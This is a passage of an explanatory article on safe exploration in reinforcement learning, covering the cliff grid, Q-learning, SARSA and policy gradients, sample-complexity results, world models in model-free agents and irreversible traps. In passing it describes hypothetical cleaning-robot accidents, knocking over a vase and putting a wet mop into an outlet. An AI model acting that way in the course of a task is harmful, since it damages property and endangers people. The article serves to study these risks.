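# Safe Exploration When Actions Can Be Judged Only by Their Outcomes

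## What is outcome-only learning, and what makes its exploration unsafe?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it comes to favour the actions that brought higher rewards. Nobody shows the program the correct action, and the reward for one action doesn't show what another would have brought. This kind of signal is outcome feedback, whether it is a reward, a penalty or a plain failure. Programs have learned from it to play backgammon and video games, and researchers have applied it to robots, helicopters and tax collection.

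A program that learns from outcomes alone has to try an action to find out what it does. It therefore has to explore, which means taking actions that do not currently look best in order to learn about them. Exploration does little harm when the worst outcome is a lost game, but a machine that can break itself or injure somebody may do so the first time it tries a bad action. Safe exploration avoids or limits harm throughout learning, not only once learning has finished.

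### The cliff grid

The Farama Foundation's *Cliff Walking*, a small teaching example, contains all the parts of the problem. This test environment for learning programs is a grid four rows high and twelve columns wide. The player starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach the bottom-right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. The player loses 1 point for an ordinary move and 100 for a move onto the cliff, which also sends the player back to the start. The attempt, or episode, ends only when the player reaches the goal.

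The player is the agent, or learner. Its state is the cell it occupies. There are 37 states: the 36 cells of the upper three rows and the starting corner. The cliff and the goal are not included because the agent never stands on the cliff, and reaching the goal ends the episode. In each state the agent has four actions: up, right, down and left. The rewards are −1 and −100. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. For example, one policy is to go up from the start, right along the row above the cliff, and down at the last column.

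The agent's task is to make its expected return as large as possible. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 1, every move counts in full, but with γ = 0.9, a fall on the tenth move from now counts as about −39 instead of −100. The discount factor therefore also determines how much a distant harm affects the current choice of action.

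A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The cliff grid meets this condition because moving down from a given cell has the same effect however the agent reached that cell. The transition model is the part of the process that gives the probability of each possible next state for each action in each state.

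### Learning with and without a model

Thirty-seven states with four actions each make 148 state-action pairs. A simple model-free learner keeps a table with one number, called the action value, for each pair. The action value is the learner's estimate of the total future reward from taking that action in that state and following a given policy afterwards. Other model-free learners adjust the policy directly. Neither kind estimates a transition model, which a model-based learner uses to predict consequences before acting. The model-based learner either estimates this model or receives it from its designers.

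The difference matters most for an action that the agent has never taken. Suppose the agent is directly above the cliff and has never moved down from that cell. The model-free table still holds the programmer's initial value for that move, often zero. Every move the agent has tried brought a negative reward, so an initial zero is the highest value in that cell, and a learner that picks the highest-valued action steps off the edge. A model-based learner with a map of the grid can compute that moving down ends on the cliff with a reward of −100, and can choose another move.

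This is mostly due to the map. A learner that builds its model entirely from its own experience has no entry for the untried move either, unless it generalises from similar moves elsewhere. Even then, it may correctly predict that "down" leads one cell lower but have no estimate of the penalty there, if it has never fallen and nobody has supplied the information. Model-free learners can also generalise when they use a neural network instead of a table, but their estimates for untried actions are guesses of varying quality. With a plain table they can't generalise, and in the simplest methods a fall changes only the entry for the cell and move that led to it. Eleven of the 148 pairs of cell and move lead onto the cliff (down from each of the ten cells above it, and right from the start), so a learner that tries every pair once falls eleven times.

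### From puzzle boxes to programs

Psychologists studied this kind of learning before engineers did. Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the animal pulled a loop, turned a button or pressed a lever. At first a cat clawed and bit at everything within reach until it made the right movement by accident. Over repeated trials it gradually stopped making the useless movements. One cat took 160 seconds to get out on its first trial and 7 on its twenty-fourth. Thorndike also released some cats whenever they licked themselves, and they learned to do that too, although licking has no sensible connection with a door. In 1911 he called this principle the law of effect: responses followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, and responses followed by discomfort become less so.

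Alan Turing described a similar machine in 1948, in which pain signals cancelled tentative choices and pleasure signals made them permanent. Twenty years later, Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers had a program learn to balance a pole on a moving cart. Its only feedback was a failure signal, which came when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of its track. Richard Bellman had separately developed the mathematics of Markov decision processes in his work on optimal control in the 1950s, and Chris Watkins combined the two lines of work in 1989.

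The pole-balancing program could learn by failing because a fallen pole can be set upright again. A reset is an outside intervention that returns a system to a starting state, whatever has happened. Much of the success of trial and error depends on resets.

### What "cannot be predicted" can mean

People often say that a learner of this kind cannot predict what its actions will do. This can describe three different situations, and more data fully resolves only one of them.

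The dynamics may be unknown, meaning that each move has a definite effect, or definite odds, that the learner has not yet found out. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) calls this parameter uncertainty. Data removes it, and in the ordinary cliff grid one trial of a move from a given cell is enough, because the same move from the same cell always has the same effect. But collecting the data is unsafe, because the learner finds out about the moves onto the cliff by making them and falling.

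The outcome may also be random, which García and Fernández call inherent uncertainty. In the Farama Foundation's slippery version of the grid, the player sometimes moves at right angles to the intended direction, so an agent walking along the edge can fall without having chosen to. With enough trials, a learner can estimate how often it slips, but it cannot predict whether the next step will be a slip. It can use the estimate to keep further from the edge.

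Finally, the learner may keep no model. After a thousand trips through the grid, a model-free learner has good estimates of the reward that follows each familiar move, but no record of where any move leads. More trips will not change that, because the learner is not designed to keep such a record. This hardly matters for familiar moves, since a low action value is enough to steer the agent away. But for moves the agent has not tried, it has no useful value and no way to work one out.

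### Poor, irreversible and catastrophic actions

The danger of trying a new action depends on how bad that action can be. Moving up in the middle of the grid, when the agent could have gone right, only adds two moves. Falling off the cliff brings a large penalty, but the agent can recover from that too, because the rules return it to the start and it can still find the best route. The grid therefore understates how dangerous exploration can be.

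An action is irreversible if the agent can never return to the earlier state, but irreversible actions are not always harmful. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes an office-cleaning robot that has to treat stray candy wrappers differently from stray phones. Incinerating either one is irreversible, but only destroying the phone harms anyone.

A catastrophe is harm that no later good performance can repair. For example, a robot helicopter that crashes and destroys itself cannot fly again. A learner may also survive its mistake but end up in a trap, which is a set of poor states that it cannot leave. In both cases, the learner cannot make up for its mistake by performing better later, so the usual justification for trial and error, that early mistakes are worth the skill they build, does not apply.

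### Why a safe final policy is not enough

Much research judges a learner by its final policy, which is reasonable for the cliff grid. The 2009 Reinforcement Learning Competition did the same with a helicopter control task, scoring performance after the learning phase. The winners, Martín H. and Lope, began with neural networks that copied error-free teacher policies and allowed only slight changes to them. García and Fernández argue that avoiding crashes during learning, which the competition did not score, is of particular interest for real robots that learn while operating rather than in a simulator.

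With such a robot, the crashes happen during learning, before there is a finished policy. Two learners may learn the same safe way of flying, one after five crashes and the other after five hundred, and we could not detect that difference by testing their finished policies. If the first crash destroys the only helicopter, there is no finished policy to test. Learning also does not always have a clear end, since a system that keeps adapting while in use is still exploring.

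Definitions of safe reinforcement learning do not always require safety during learning. García and Fernández define it as learning that respects safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". This definition includes methods that apply the constraints only to the finished policy, even though such methods may cause harm during learning.

### The 2016 framing

Amodei and colleagues identified safe exploration as one of the problems of AI safety. They studied accidents, in which a system designed for one task produces harmful results its designers did not expect, and sorted them by where the design went wrong. In the first category, the designer specifies the wrong objective. In the second, the objective is right but impractical to check often. In the third, which includes safe exploration, the objective is right but the learning process itself causes harm.

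The cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates the difference between a faulty objective and unsafe exploration. If the robot knocks over a vase because its reward counts only the cleaning, the objective is at fault, and perfect learning would not help. If it puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet while trying out ways of mopping, the reward may well include a heavy penalty for doing so, but the robot has not yet received it.

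They asked for exploration without "negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploration". This standard allows some harm if the learner learns enough to justify it. A fall in the cliff grid is easily acceptable by this standard. The standard is hard to apply to a catastrophe, because the learner would have to estimate the harm before experiencing any of it.

Common methods of exploration do not attempt such an estimate. Epsilon-greedy picks a random action a fixed share of the time. R-max treats whatever is unexplored as promising, much as the zeros in the cliff table make untried moves look promising. Amodei and colleagues warned that more sophisticated methods, which follow one exploratory plan over a long stretch, could do more harm than random moves if the plan is bad. They noted that engineers often program the protection by hand. For example, a helicopter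 that comes too close to the ground stops following its learned policy and climbs. This works when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, which is unlikely for a system that runs a power grid. But even a little prior knowledge can help a lot. In their example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

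The taxonomy became a common point of reference. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the taxonomy's problems with a real-world case each, to find what such frameworks leave out.

### Changing the objective or changing the exploration

Amodei and colleagues judged safe exploration to be arguably the most studied of their five problems. One of the reviews they cited, a survey by García and Fernández, divides the methods into those that change what the learner tries to maximise and those that keep the objective but change how the learner explores.

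The survey uses an example from the researcher Matthias Heger to show how changing the objective can change which policy a learner chooses. One policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and another 310 + 2γ, so a learner that maximises expected return chooses the first. But the first policy's return can be as low as 44 + 2γ, while the second's never falls below 310 + 2γ, so the second is much better under a worst-case criterion. Other methods in this group subtract a measure of risk from the return, or maximise the return while keeping some other quantity within a bound, such as a constraint cost, which is a separate signal that measures harm. Such methods can be too cautious. When Chris Gaskett tested a worst-case version of a standard learning rule on a cliff grid with random outcomes, it was extremely pessimistic.

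A new objective does not by itself prevent the first failure, since the learner still has to find out which actions score badly under it. García and Fernández criticize constrained methods for this reason, arguing that they do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term. They also acknowledge that a learner with a different objective will explore differently, so changing the objective is not fully separate from changing the exploration.

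Methods that change exploration directly either guide it with a measure of risk or draw on outside knowledge, which may be a set of starting values, a record of demonstrations, or advice from a teacher during learning. According to the survey, a learner in a high-risk environment cannot completely avoid undesirable situations without some knowledge from outside its own interaction, because random exploration has to visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad. Even a learner that starts with sound values will, if it keeps exploring, eventually reach states that its initial knowledge does not cover, where it must again learn by trial and error.

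## How does learning without a model work, and what does it save and cost?

A model-free learner uses the outcomes it observes to improve its later choices. Q-learning and SARSA do this by updating a table of action values, while policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. These methods differ in how they treat the risk that their exploration creates.

### Q-learning

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, changes one entry in the table of action values after every move. Suppose the agent is in state s, takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning then makes this change:

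Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) · Q(s, a) + η · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Q(s, a) is the table entry for action a in state s, and the arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old entry. The maximum is the highest entry for any action a′ that the agent could take in the next state s′, and γ is the discount factor. The sum in square brackets is the target, which adds the reward just received to the table's best current estimate of all later reward. The step size η lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the entry moves towards the target.

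In this cliff grid example, every table entry starts at zero, with η = 0.5 and γ = 1. Cell B is directly above the cliff, and cell A, immediately to its left, is also above the cliff.

- The agent moves right from A to B and loses 1 point. All four entries in B are 0, so the entry for "right" in A becomes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0) = −0.5.
- It then moves down from B, falls, loses 100 points and finds itself back at the start, where the best entry is still 0. The entry for "down" in B becomes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−100 + 0) = −50.
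- On the next trip it again moves right from A to B. The entries in B are now 0, 0, 0 and −50, and the highest is 0. The entry for "right" in A becomes 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × (−1 + 0) = −0.75.

Further falls would bring the entry for "down" in B close to its true value of −113, which is −100 for the fall and −13 for the shortest route from the start to the goal. With η = 1, one fall would have set it to −100. Smaller values of η are useful when outcomes are random, because they average out good and bad luck.

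The third update ignores the −50 for the fall because it uses the maximum value in B, on the assumption that the agent will choose the best action there. That assumption is correct for an agent that has finished exploring, but it also means that the values of moves leading to danger can be slow to drop. If every action in some state ends in disaster, the move into that state keeps a good value until the agent has tried all of them, because any untried action still has its initial value of zero, which is then the maximum.

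### What convergence demands

Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the table converges to the true action values of the best policy under two conditions. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.

To satisfy the first condition in the cliff grid, the agent must keep making each of the eleven moves onto the cliff forever. This is tolerable because a fall only reduces its score. If a fall destroyed the agent, it could not satisfy the condition, because its data would end with the first fall.

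An agent could leave out the bad moves and still find a good route, but it would lose the guarantee. It would also need to know which moves to leave out, and the update rule doesn't provide that information.

### SARSA and the edge of the cliff

Rummery and Niranjan proposed a close relative of Q-learning in 1994. Its usual name, SARSA, lists the five things that enter each update: state, action, reward, next state and next action. The rule is:

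Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) · Q(s, a) + η · [r + γ · Q(s′, a′)]

Here a′ is the action the agent takes next, whether or not it is the best one. Suppose that on the second trip, the agent arrives in B and its next action, picked at random, is "down". SARSA uses the value of that action, −50, so the entry for "right" in A becomes 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × (−1 − 50) = −25.75, compared with −0.75 under Q-learning. SARSA thus estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, including its random moves, while Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy regardless of how the agent acts.

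The difference determines which route each method learns. An agent that explores with epsilon-greedy at a rate of 0.1 picks a random action on one move in ten. Each of the four actions is equally likely to be picked, so the chance of a random move in any particular direction is 0.1 / 4 = 2.5%. The shortest route runs along the edge and passes through all eleven states in which one wrong move leads onto the cliff. The chance of getting through all eleven without a fall is 0.975¹¹, or about 76%, so about one trip in four includes a fall. Random moves in harmless directions change this figure slightly.

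On the edge route, the agent has to start again after each fall, so it falls about 0.32 times for every time it reaches the goal. This route loses about 47 points per completed trip, counting the penalties and repeated moves but not the harmless detours. The route one row higher takes 15 moves instead of 13, but it loses only about 18 points. Apart from the risk at the start, the agent falls from this higher route only if it makes two bad random moves close together.

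SARSA counts the effects of the agent's random moves, so it compares a return of about −47 for the route along the edge with about −18 for the route farther away, and learns to keep away from the edge. Q-learning compares the returns the agent would get without random moves, −13 along the edge and −15 farther away, and learns to walk along the edge. It keeps falling as long as it explores, but its route is better once exploration stops. If the designers gradually reduce the exploration rate to zero, SARSA also moves to the edge.

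Q-learning ignores only the randomness that the agent itself introduces. On the slippery version of the grid, where the floor causes the slips, it also learns to keep its distance.

SARSA, too, learns caution only from falls. Both methods start with tables of zeros, so at first an agent using either one is about equally likely to step off the edge. SARSA doesn't prevent the first fall, but it reduces the harm that continues after the agent has learned where the cliff is, which can be a large part of the total.

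### Policy gradients

A policy gradient method works on a policy π with adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. In the basic version, REINFORCE, the agent finishes an episode and then makes the following change for each action it took:

θ ← θ + α · (G − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

α is a step size and G is the return from that action to the end of the episode. The term ∇ log π(a | s), a gradient, gives the direction in which the parameters have to move to make the action more probable. b is a baseline, a reference return that may depend on the state but not on the action. Actions that led to more than the baseline become more probable and the others less so.

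The baseline makes a large difference in practice. Suppose the agent is above the cliff in the sixth column and its policy chooses only between "right" and "down". A single parameter θ sets the probability of "right" to 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). When θ = 0, this probability is 50%, and the gradient term is +0.5 for "right" and −0.5 for "down". If the agent plays perfectly afterwards, the return is −7 for "right" and −113 for "down".

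With α = 0.01 and no baseline, a successful trip changes θ by 0.01 × (−7) × 0.5 = −0.035. The agent becomes slightly less likely to repeat the better action, because every return in this grid is negative. With a baseline of −20, the same trip raises θ by 0.065. With that baseline, a fall changes θ by 0.01 × (−93) × (−0.5) = +0.465, which raises the probability of "right" to about 61%.

An agent like this explores because its policy is random. If it starts with a 50% chance of choosing "down", it steps off the edge on half of its first visits. But it can also give up a bad action without ever trying it, because probabilities must add up to 1 and each success with "right" makes "down" rarer. Good actions that the agent has not tried become rarer in the same way.

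### What the learner saves

Most practitioners prefer model-free methods, and *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) attributes this preference to the methods' simplicity and scalability.

Learning without a model requires less storage. A table of action values has one entry for each pair of state and action, while a transition model has one for each combination of state, action and possible next state. For the cliff grid, the table has 148 entries and the model has 148 × 37 = 5,476. For a problem with a million states and four actions, the table has 4 million entries and the model has 4 trillion.

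The comparison is less one-sided when the model is compact. In the ordinary cliff grid, each move has a single result, so a list of 148 next states is a complete model. *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2018) gives another case, linear-quadratic control, a standard engineering problem. The state is a list of n numbers, such as positions and speeds, and the agent's input is a list of d numbers. The next state is a linear function of both plus random noise, and the cost depends on the squares of these numbers. Storing a model takes about n(n + d) numbers, and storing the action values takes about (n + d)². For n = 10 and d = 3, that is 130 numbers for the model and 169 for the action values.

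A model-free learner also needs less computation when it acts. In the cliff grid, it compares four numbers and takes the action with the highest number. A model-based learner that plans has to work out where sequences of moves would lead, which can take far longer than the move itself.

Finally, a model-free learner cannot make a planning error caused by a wrong model. If a planner's map shows the cliff as ordinary floor, the planner will choose the eleven-move route straight along the bottom row on every trip until something corrects the map. Tu and Recht report a rule of thumb among practitioners that model-free methods need more data but generally perform better in the end, because model bias doesn't affect them.

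This saving has a drawback for safety. A designer can check a planner's predictions and block a bad action before the planner takes it, but with a model-free learner the designer has only the action value to check.

### What the learner pays in samples

In exchange for these savings, learning without a model needs more experience. When that experience comes from the real world, it also brings more harm. If the learner falls once every four trips, a method that needs ten times as many trips leads to ten times as many falls.

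Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, worked out how much experience Q-learning needs, up to logarithmic factors. They assumed a simulator that supplies a fresh sample of every action in every state in each round, and rewards between 0 and 1. To bring every entry of the table within ε of its true value, Q-learning needs on the order of

|S| · |A| / ((1 − γ)⁴ · ε²)

samples in the worst case, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Earlier analyses had only established an upper bound with a fifth power of 1/(1 − γ). The best that any method can guarantee has a third power, and model-based methods achieve it.

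The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the number of samples Q-learning needs by about 10,000, and the number the best possible method needs by about 1,000. Q-learning's disadvantage is therefore largest when consequences arrive late.

Q-learning's sample requirement grows with the fourth power because of over-estimation. To prove that the fourth power is unavoidable for Q-learning, Li and colleagues built a problem with four states, one of which has two identical actions. Suppose both actions are worth 7.5, and the learner's estimate of each is equally likely to be 6.5 or 8.5. Each estimate is right on average, but the update uses the larger of the two, which is 8.5 three times out of four and so averages 8. The error then spreads to earlier states, because their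 targets use this value. When each state has only one action, there is no maximum to take, and the same method needs no more than the lowest achievable number of samples. Over-estimation is a problem in dangerous settings because it makes actions look better than they are.

A learner can avoid this loss without building a transition model. In *Variance-reduced Q-learning is minimax optimal* (2019), Wainwright closed the gap, up to a logarithmic factor, with a version of Q-learning that works in rounds. Each round begins by freezing a copy of the table and averaging many samples to estimate the average update to that copy quite precisely. For each new sample during the round, the algorithm then computes the updates to the current table and the frozen copy, and takes the difference. Random variation in the sample affects both updates similarly, so it largely cancels. Adding the difference to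 the precise average gives an update with much less noise. Boveiri and Mohajerin Esfahani reached the best achievable rate with another model-free algorithm in *Variance-Reduced Cascade Q-learning* (2024). The gap in these tables is therefore a weakness of plain Q-learning, not of model-free learning in general.

All of these results rely on a simulator that can sample every action, including the disastrous ones, without risk. Li and colleagues also analysed an agent that must move through its environment and learn from one continuous trajectory. The main term then contains 1/μ_min instead of |S| · |A|, where μ_min is the share of time the agent spends on the state-action pair it visits least. A second term accounts for the time it takes for the starting point to stop affecting the process.

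An agent that rarely steps off the cliff has a small μ_min and needs a long trajectory. The expected number of visits to the rarest state-action pair is the trajectory's length times μ_min, so in the main term of the guarantee, the longer trajectory offsets the smaller μ_min. More cautious exploration therefore spreads the dangerous trials over a longer period without reducing the number the guarantee requires. The guarantee is stricter than most agents need, because it requires an accurate value for every action, and an agent can learn that a cliff is bad without knowing exactly how bad.

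The analysis also assumes that the process is ergodic, meaning here that it settles into a fixed long-run pattern that includes every state and action. A trap breaks this assumption because an agent that enters never leaves, so the long-run share of every state-action pair outside is zero and the bound becomes infinite.

### The gap in linear-quadratic control

Tu and Recht compared a model-based and a model-free method for estimating the value of a given controller on the linear-quadratic problem described above. The model-based method fits the dynamics to the data and computes the value from the fit. The model-free method is least-squares temporal difference learning, a standard choice. On one family of problems, the model-free method's expected squared error was at least n times as large, where n is the number of state variables.

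They compared a model-based method with REINFORCE for finding a good controller, giving each method N trials of T steps. They scored each method by the expected extra cost of its controller compared with the best one. The table gives the results, without constant factors, for another simple family of problems.

| Method | Extra cost after N trials | Ratio to model-based for n = 10, d = 3, T = 20 |
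|---|---|---|
| Model-based | nd / N | 1 |
| REINFORCE, simple baseline | T²dn³ / N | 40,000 |
| REINFORCE, value function as baseline | Tdn² / N | 200 |
| REINFORCE, advantage function | d²n / N | 3 |

The simple baseline is effectively no baseline. The value function gives the expected return from each state, and the advantage function gives how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Tu and Recht assumed that the learner was given both functions exactly. A real learner has to estimate them, so the two lower ratios make REINFORCE look better than it would be in practice. Tu and Recht also proved that no method can improve on the model-based rate for this family by more than a constant factor.

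The results hold in the limit of many trials, and Tu and Recht chose problems simple enough for REINFORCE to reach the best controller. The gap can also be wider. They cite Sun and colleagues, who showed that for one class of structured problems, every model-free method needs twice as many samples for each extra step of the horizon, or over a million for 20 steps, while a model-based method needs a number that grows only polynomially.

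The model-based learner can still do harm while it learns. In Tu and Recht's comparison, it collects data by feeding random inputs into the system. This is harmless there because they assume the system is stable and settles down by itself. On a machine that needs constant correction, such as a helicopter, random inputs would probably cause a crash. Tu and Recht also score only the finished controller, so the score leaves out any harm done during learning. Needing fewer samples gives the learner fewer chances to do harm, but some of the harm that remains may be just as severe.

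### Do such learners really have no model?

A model-free method does not deliberately build a transition model, but the network it trains might come to contain one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that under certain conditions the network must contain one.

Their theorem is about agents that can pursue many different goals on request. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then taking a certain action in another, or a choice between several such sequences. The length of the longest sequence is the goal's depth. The agent must succeed, on every goal up to depth n, at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Then anyone who can put goals to the agent and watch its choices can estimate every transition probability P in the environment, with an error of at most

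√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with P = 0.5 and a perfect agent (δ = 0) at depth 51, the error is at most 0.1. This bound shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer sequences.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Each bet fixes a state, an action and a possible next state, and gives the agent two ways to succeed. It can open with one move and succeed if at most k of the next 50 tries of the action lead to the chosen next state, or open with a different move and succeed if more than k do. A competent agent opens with the move that matches the more likely result. As k increases, the agent switches moves at some point, and if it switches at about 15, the transition probability must be about 15 / 50 = 0.3.

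Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of this procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. Even so, the recovered model's average error fell with goal depth at about the rate in the formula.

They conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. The cliff learner described earlier is consistent with this conclusion, because it has a single goal and takes no requests. Its 148 numbers are compatible with many layouts of the grid. They also prove that an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action need not contain any model, and that an observer can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from the agent's choices.

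The theorem's assumptions exclude the situations in which exploration is most dangerous. The environment must be finite and have fixed rules, the agent must fully observe the environment's state, and every state must be reachable from every other. This last condition rules out traps and irreversible actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random and to partially observed environments, and shows that a smaller set of goals is enough, but it still requires that every state be reachable from every other.

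Rare events are a further weakness. For a transition with a probability of 1%, the formula with n = 51 and δ = 0 allows an error of about 2 percentage points, so a perfect agent at that depth could behave as if the event never happened. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent need not learn low-probability transitions, and a rare disaster is one of these.

They suggest that people could extract the model from a capable agent and use it to check plans or explore safely. This might help once an agent is competent, but the theorem doesn't cover how the agent became competent or how much damage it did while learning. In their experiment, the agents learned from data that a random policy had produced.

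### Planning in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines the inside of a network that learned the puzzle Sokoban by a model-free method over 250 million moves. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network processes each position several times before it chooses a move.

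The researchers first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's internal activity whether the agent would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had to wait a few steps before moving.

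A network could contain such information without using it, so Bush and colleagues also changed the internal activity. They built levels with a short and a long route and altered the activity to represent the long one. Changing the activity in the last of the network's three layers made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size had these effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases.

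Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a network of the same design and identified part of how it plans. Certain parts of its memory store the future path of the boxes and the player, with each part storing moves in one direction. The weights that connect these parts encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a transition model. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a planned path and erase its last steps, so that another path can form. When the researchers stopped 59 of these path-storing parts from carrying information from one move to the next, the share of puzzles solved dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other parts lowered it by 10.5%. They found similar structures in four other networks they had trained separately.

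So a network can learn to look ahead without being given a model. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in one other game and one other type of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. Sokoban is also an easy place to learn about irreversible mistakes, because the rules are simple and the whole board is visible. An agent that ruins a puzzle loses only the rest of that puzzle and then gets a new one, whereas a robot that breaks gets no such reset.

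## Can a learner avoid a catastrophe it has never experienced?

Without resets, a learner needs to recognise a disastrous action before taking it, and it cannot do so from outcome feedback alone. A problem with two actions and a single choice that matters is enough to prove this.

### Heaven or Hell

Marcus Hutter described the problem in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, and Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call it "Heaven or Hell" in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. An agent has two actions, and its first choice gives it a reward of either 1 (heaven) or 0 (hell) on every step from then on. The left action leads to heaven in one possible world and the right action does in another, and the agent can't observe any difference between the two worlds before it chooses.

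Suppose the run lasts 1,000 steps. Any strategy amounts to starting with the left action with some probability p. Its expected reward is 1,000p in the world where left is heaven and 1,000(1 − p) in the other. These add up to 1,000, so in at least one of the worlds the agent's expected reward is 500 or less. Neither a better learning algorithm nor a transition model can change this, because the agent has no data when it makes the choice, and data it collects afterward can't help it.

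Regret is the gap between the reward a learner collected and what a reference policy would have collected. In Heaven or Hell, an agent that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 500 against a policy that knows the way to heaven. Theorists usually want regret to be sublinear, growing more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average loss per step falls towards zero. The coin-tossing agent's expected average loss stays at 0.5 per step however long the run is.

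Suppose a third action brings 0.4 on every step for certain. An agent that always takes it never enters hell, yet its regret is 600, worse than the coin-tosser's 500. Regret counts missed gains and actual harm in the same units, so a result about regret does not always apply to safety.

### How standard guarantees escape

Many learning algorithms have nevertheless been proven to achieve sublinear regret. These proofs assume, in some form, that the learner can recover from any mistake.

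Periodic resets are the simplest form of recovery. If the agent returns to the start every 100 steps, it loses 100 points by entering hell once and learns which action to avoid. Over 1,000 episodes, it collects at least 99,900 of a possible 100,000 points.

In a bandit problem, the learner chooses repeatedly among options, and no choice affects what later choices bring. Liaw and Plaut (2026) point out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that it is enough in this setting to assume that rewards are bounded. If a wrong choice never loses more than 1 point, trying each of ten options 50 times loses at most 500 points, which is negligible over a long enough run.

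When actions do change the state, the usual assumption is that the learner can always get back. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with the diameter D. For each pair of states, take the policy that gets from one to the other fastest on average. D is the longest of these average times. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, their algorithm has a regret after T steps of about

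D · S · √(A · T)

up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. A run 100 times as long therefore brings only about ten times the regret. Their algorithm explores by optimism: it considers all the models that fit its data and acts on the most favourable one. This is affordable because a wrong turn costs about D steps of reward at most.

The cliff grid has a diameter of 14, the number of moves from the start to the top-right corner. By this measure a fall is a shortcut, since it is the quickest way back to the start. If a fall instead left the player at the foot of the cliff permanently, no policy would lead from there to any other cell, so the diameter would be infinite and the bound would no longer limit the regret. Auer and colleagues wrote that a finite diameter "seems necessary for interesting bounds".

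*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) uses a similar condition, the recoverability assumption, for environments that need not be Markov decision processes. It requires that an agent's early behaviour eventually stops affecting the best result it can still achieve. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws a possible environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then draws again. Thompson sampling has sublinear regret under the recoverability assumption and a condition on how the agent discounts future rewards.

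Without recoverability, regret can grow linearly with time even for an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises discounted reward. Suppose the discount factor is 0.5, and the agent can take either 1 point now and nothing afterwards, or 0.4 points on every step. The discounted totals are 1 and 0.8, so it takes the single point. After 1,000 steps it has 1 point instead of 400.

In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008), Ryabko and Hutter identified traps, situations a learner cannot recover from, as the main difficulty for learners whose actions affect their environment. They found that ruling out traps does not ensure that a learner can find the best long-run behaviour, but proved that it can under a further condition called value-stability.

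### A goal that forgives old mistakes

If an environment may contain traps, theorists can judge the agent by a weaker standard. Hutter suggested comparing the agent with the best policy from its current position, so that a wrong first choice in Heaven or Hell counts as one error rather than the loss of every later reward. He thought this fairer to an agent that had too little information to choose correctly. Plaut and colleagues object that under this standard an agent in hell counts as successful, since all its actions are now equally good.

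*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what even this forgiving goal requires. In the paper's setting, the environment can be anything whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. Its rules may change over time, it may never return to an earlier state, and nobody resets it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is its expected discounted future reward, scaled so that a reward of 1 on every step gives a value of 1.

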